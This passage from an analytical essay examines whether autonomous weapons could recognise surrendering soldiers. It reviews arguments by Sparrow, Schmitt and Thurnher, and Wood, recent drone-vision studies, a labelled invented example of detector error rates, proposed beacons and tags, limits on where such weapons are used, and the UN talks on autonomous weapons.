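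The other reason was that the signs of surrender depend on context, varying between countries and types of unit. A tank crew, for example, usually turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out on top of the vehicle or stands beside it. Sparrow concluded that recognising surrender is basically a matter of recognising three intentions: the soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third is needed because surrender works somewhat like a promise. When a soldier who means it gives the signal properly, the signal itself ends his status as a lawful target.

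Feigned surrender adds another difficulty, because the machine must judge whether soldiers really intend to surrender. It might recognise a trick if men raised their hands and then opened fire. But if the same unit raised its hands again an hour later, the machine would have to work out whether the men meant it this time. Soldiers could easily defeat a weapon that couldn't detect such tricks by raising their hands whenever it came near and going back to fighting once it had moved on.

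Sparrow argues that even soldiers who surrendered sincerely would be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no troops could come to collect them. He worries that armies would then suspect every surrender to a machine, which would be disastrous for soldiers who meant it.

People miss surrenders too, so Sparrow set out three possible standards for a machine. It could match what soldiers actually achieve in combat, including the careless ones, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, or come close to perfection. Someone who cares mainly about reducing deaths should accept the first, because replacing soldiers with a machine that made fewer mistakes would save lives. Someone who thinks each surrendering person has a right to protection should want at least the second, because sending a robot doesn't reduce what an army owes that person. Sparrow left the choice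 open, but doubted that machines would soon meet even the lowest standard in every setting.

He also considers requiring a human's permission before the weapon attacks. Requiring it for every attack would work, but would give up the main advantages of autonomy, which are speed and the ability to fight without a communications link. Requiring it only in difficult cases doesn't solve the problem, because the weapon would still attack a surrendering man without permission if it had wrongly classified him as a fighter with high confidence.

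In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving system in natural light. This argument from perception is weaker now that software routinely finds people in drone video as the first step in a larger program. His argument from context holds up better, but it assumes that the machine must read intentions.

### Two defences of autonomous weapons

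In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught law at the US Naval War College, defend autonomous weapons against a proposed ban. They distinguish a weapon that is unlawful in itself, such as a biological weapon, from a lawful weapon used unlawfully, such as a rifle fired at a prisoner. They argue that even a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert.

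Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that software for recognising intent was at an early stage. But pilots already fire at targets beyond visual range without reading anyone's intentions, and human judgement in combat can be worse than the instruments. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close enough to look at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and still mistook them for Iraqi ones. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law requires attackers to act reasonably and can't hold a machine to a higher standard than a person.

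The article is about protecting civilians and mentions surrender only to note that the law already forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. Its desert example doesn't account for the tank crews, who might surrender, as Iraqi soldiers did in remote desert in 1991. Limiting a weapon to an area without civilians therefore doesn't remove the need to recognise surrender.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026), a military ethics researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the machine has to recognise a set of visible actions, not work out what a soldier is thinking. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so that person must make the intention clear. The recognised signals also usually involve giving up the means to fight, for instance by laying down a weapon.

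Wood has the better reading of the treaty on this point. Anyone could see, without knowing their thoughts, that the three men in the courtyard had come out with their hands up and lain down. But a machine would still have to interpret such actions, and it would have to keep interpreting a man's movements after recognising his surrender, because the protection ends with a hostile act or an attempt to escape. It might also have to recognise a signal that was unusual but clear in the circumstances.

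Wood has less support for the factual claim that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some existing systems already do. In the supporting note, Wood cites two publications from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns, and writes only that people claim these systems can recognise several signs of surrender. The note gives no error rates, so it can't support the word "reliably".

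Wood accepts in a note that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are *hors de combat*, because Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The exception is when an army uses them in a way that makes this ability unnecessary, such as for a single strike that can't hit the wounded again. A missile that explodes once might qualify. A Droid with 480 rounds or more can shoot the first man out of a house and then the second, so an autonomous version would need some way to recognise surrender even on Wood's view.

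The disagreement stems from different premises. Sparrow thinks recognising surrender means recognising intentions, whereas Wood thinks a clear outward expression is enough. Sparrow was writing about ethics and left the law to others, so he can ask for more than the reasonable conduct that satisfies Schmitt and Thurnher. Sparrow and Wood also differ about when someone has to make the judgement. Wood thinks commanders comply with the law by choosing a suitable weapon for each mission, whatever the weapon's limits. Sparrow suspects that an army may also owe it to each person the weapon is about to strike to check whether that person has surrendered.

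Wood lists Sparrow's article among works that confuse a weapon's general abilities with particular uses of it. That criticism seems unfair, because Sparrow accepts several uses of weapons that can't recognise surrender, including attacks on submerged submarines.

### What recent tests measured

No known test from 2025 or 2026 measured how often software recognises a surrendering soldier. The closest is a British study of wounded soldiers by Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*. Their system is meant to help medics decide whom to treat first, and a person makes the final decision. A small drone filmed healthy cadets acting out six behaviours: an arm injury, a head injury, limping, walking and then collapsing, crawling, and running. The cadets also wore chest straps that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and movement.

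The best versions of the system identified the right behaviour 85.7 per cent of the time using video and sensor readings together, and 71.4 per cent of the time using video alone. The lower figure is more relevant to surrender, because a surrendering Russian soldier won't be wearing a Ukrainian chest strap. The sensor readings were also partly artificial, because Ahmad and colleagues used intensive-care records to alter the healthy cadets' readings to resemble those of injured people.

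Nearly all the reported scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests a tiny test set, perhaps only seven clips. If so, the difference between 71.4 and 85.7 per cent is a single clip, and both figures are weak evidence of performance on a real battlefield.

Two versions of the software recognised every example of running, crawling, limping and collapsing, but both misclassified some arm or head injuries. One classified an arm injury as a collapse, and the other classified a head injury as an arm injury. One version identified head injuries largely by a hand raised to the head. A surrendering soldier with his hands on his head might look much the same, and the software had no category for surrender.

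Ahmad and colleagues also had trouble keeping track of individual cadets. When cadets overlapped, swapped places or left the picture and came back, the tracking software sometimes gave them new identities, and the researchers had to match them up again by position and direction of movement. If an armed robot made the same mistake, a man who had surrendered could lose his protection.

A basic obstacle is the lack of a category for surrender. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) points out that targeting with machine learning requires people to sort potential targets into categories. Shatnawi (2026), in *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset*, published 7,985 images for training military drones, with labels for tanks, drones, soldiers and other people. A detector trained only on those labels could correctly mark a man with his hands up as a soldier,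 but it would have no label to show that he was surrendering.

Better training material may exist. In March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would let Ukrainian and allied companies use millions of combat drone videos to train targeting software, according to DroneXL (2026). The archive includes soldiers jumping out of trenches and throwing things at approaching drones, which could help software distinguish throwing something at a drone from throwing a weapon away. But somebody would have to find and label the surrenders. Fedorov counted a little over 100 surrenders for the whole winter, according to UNITED24 Media. Software trained on millions of attacks and a few hundred surrenders could score well overall while missing most of the surrenders.

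Distance makes surrender harder to recognise. Ukrainian software now recognises equipment and other objects at about 1 kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS. At 1 kilometre, a camera with a 5-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide would show a standing man about 40 pixels tall, but his hand only about 2 pixels across. The software might therefore recognise a soldier long before the picture showed whether his hand was empty.

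### An invented example of the error rates

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an autonomous weapon's detector scans 1,000 soldiers, 10 of whom are surrendering, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly.

| | Detector signals surrender | Detector signals no surrender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not surrendering | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

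For every 1,000 soldiers it sees, the detector misses an average of 0.5 who are surrendering and wrongly flags 49.5 who are not. Only 9.5 of its 59 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct, although the detector is "95 per cent accurate". Soldiers who are not surrendering outnumber those who are by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

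The share of correct alarms falls as surrender becomes rarer. If one soldier in every 1,000 were surrendering, only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

The two errors have different consequences. If the detector misses a surrender, the weapon may kill someone the law protects, and other soldiers may conclude that surrendering to a machine is pointless. If it mistakenly detects a surrender, the weapon does not fire at a soldier who is still fighting, and he may escape, destroy the robot or kill a Ukrainian later.

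A detector typically gives each person a score and signals surrender when the score is above a threshold. Some surrendering soldiers will score low, perhaps because a wall hides one arm, and some fighters will score high, perhaps because they are climbing. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more surrenders but also raises more false alarms. In the example, a lower threshold might catch 99 per cent of surrenders but flag 20 per cent of the others. The detector would then miss 0.1 surrendering soldiers on average and raise 198 false alarms. A higher threshold might catch only 80 per cent of surrenders and flag 1 per cent of the others, which means two missed surrenders and about 10 false alarms. Only a better detector or better information can reduce both errors.

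A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Let *p* be the probability that a soldier is surrendering, and suppose that killing a surrendering man is *K* times as bad as sparing a fighter. The weapon should then hold fire whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*K* + 1). If *K* is 50, the threshold is about 2 per cent, so the weapon should spare a flagged soldier if the probability that he is surrendering is 16 per cent. If *K* is 5, the threshold is almost 17 per cent, and the weapon would shoot the same soldier. Whoever chooses *K*, possibly months before the weapon is used, is therefore deciding how many surrendering men it will kill.

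Schmitt and Thurnher foresaw adjustable limits of this kind for doubt about whether a person is a civilian. They thought the limit might reasonably allow an attack with more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. Applying this to surrender would be risky, because soldiers may most want to give up during heavy fighting.

The example also assumes one decision per soldier, but a real weapon would check each man many times. If it fired as soon as any one of ten checks classed him as still fighting, and the errors were independent, a surrendering man would have a 40 per cent chance of being shot. Requiring several checks to agree would reduce the risk, but by less than if the errors were independent, because a wall that hides his arm in one frame will usually hide it in the next.

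Adding an operator could reduce the number of missed surrenders but increase the number of soldiers spared by mistake. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes a system in which either the operator or the machine can stop an attack, so a protected person dies only if both misjudge him. If each missed 5 per cent of surrenders independently, both would miss 0.25 per cent. But if each also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other soldiers, the number spared by mistake would rise from 49.5 to about 97. In practice, their errors would often coincide because both would be relying on the same blurred picture.

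### Beacons, tags and agreed signals

Armies could make surrender easier to detect instead of improving the detector. Sparrow considers an electronic beacon that soldiers would switch on to surrender, with an internationally agreed signal and frequency. He finds it plausible that ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles would carry one, less plausible that every infantry unit would, and "wildly implausible" that irregular militias would.

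A beacon also solves the recognition problem only if the rules let the weapon attack anyone who hasn't switched one on, because otherwise the weapon would still have to recognise raised hands. Under those rules, a soldier whose beacon was lost or broken couldn't surrender to the machine. The three men in the courtyard would have had to carry working beacons into the house, and Russian commanders who discourage surrender would have had to issue them. Ukrainian drones could drop beacons, as they have dropped written instructions, but only to soldiers whom somebody had already found.

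Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) worked on a similar problem at the German armed forces' university and staff college. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, they propose a radar beacon for hospitals. An approaching weapon would use the beacon's signal to calculate the hospital's position, check that position in a database and then send a radio query to an electronic tag there. If the tag answered, the weapon would have to break off the attack.

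Individual soldiers can't carry such equipment, so Hinck and colleagues suggest reversing the system and putting a radio tag in every hand-held weapon. An attacking machine would treat anyone without a tag as protected. They acknowledge that all countries would have to cooperate, every manufacturer would have to make changes and all existing weapons would need new tags. A rifle lying beside a surrendered man would also still send its signal, and a soldier could remove the tag from his weapon to be treated as protected. The tags would reveal where soldiers were, which few armies would want.

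The same proposal relies on cameras to recognise wounded or surrendering people who have no device. Hinck and colleagues note that the software would have to distinguish these people from soldiers lying in ambush. Encryption and authentication could prove that a beacon was genuine, but not that the person who switched it on was sincere.

Software could learn to recognise one agreed sequence of visual signals more easily than every possible way of surrendering. The "I Want to Live" video already shows soldiers such a sequence for aerial drones, including the drone's reply. A ground robot's reply would likewise let the soldier know that the signal had worked. But a soldier who had never seen the video would keep his legal protection if he surrendered clearly in some other way, so the agreed signal could only supplement the recognition of other forms of surrender.

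### Limits on where and against what

An army could also use the weapon only where a mistake about surrender is unlikely, which Sparrow thinks is the most promising remedy. Mistakes are less likely in air-to-air combat, where there is no widely agreed way to surrender, and at sea, where ships use flags and lights that machines can recognise fairly well. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in towns or forests, and the Droid was built to fight infantry.

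Another restriction would let the weapon fire only at people who are shooting. This would have protected the men in the courtyard even if the software could not interpret their hand gestures. The rule would need a strict time limit, because a man who fired ten seconds ago may since have thrown his rifle away. It would also reduce the weapon's military value. As Sparrow points out, soldiers would quickly learn to stop shooting when the machine came near, and they would be entitled to do so. The robot could stop them from firing but couldn't attack them while they moved or prepared an assault.

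He is less impressed by proposals to attack only the enemy's equipment or to use non-lethal weapons. A shot at an artillery piece can kill its crew, and a rubber bullet can kill someone it hits in the temple.

How long a weapon operates matters as much as where. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which strike recently observed targets soon after launch, from those on a "long leash", which may wait or search for a long time. A torpedo can travel for up to forty minutes. If the enemy crew surrenders in that time, their deaths are a tragedy, but the person who fired has done nothing wrong. A weapon that waits for weeks is harder to justify, because nobody can know in advance who will come into view or whether they will have surrendered. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a mine and remains undecided about it. An autonomous Droid left to guard a position for 45 days would be a weapon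 of this kind.

In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (2026), Nardacci argues that military AI should look for signs of surrender, hold back when the signs are unclear and pass doubtful cases to a person. He doesn't claim that the law already requires any particular design, but he thinks an army that leaves out a feasible safeguard should be held accountable. The paper is advocacy by the founder of the Human Flag Association, which promotes surrender recognition as a safeguard.

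Nardacci's most useful suggestion is a set of conditions for calling the software feasible. Developers would need labelled examples from realistic settings, software fast enough for the weapon, and independent tests that measure both missed surrenders and false alarms. His proposal relies on human review, but he also argues that machines may act too fast for people to supervise them properly, which makes review least useful where he thinks it is most needed. Review works for a robot that can hold fire until someone answers, but if the link is down, the robot must either keep waiting or act on its own doubtful judgement.

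### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's eleven guiding principles, from 2019, do not mention surrender, but they state that international humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons. That law includes Article 41, which protects people who surrender.

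The convention's member states later asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. Those elements would not be binding unless governments negotiated and ratified a treaty, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026. The definition was still under discussion in 2025. According to Wood, the group's version focuses on lethal systems, even when their intended targets are equipment.

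A future treaty could protect surrendering soldiers without mentioning surrender. If it required a person to approve each attack on people, someone like the January operator would still make the decision. If it only required commanders to limit the area and duration of an attack, an autonomous robot could still encounter a man with his hands up within those limits, and whether it attacked him would again depend on its software.
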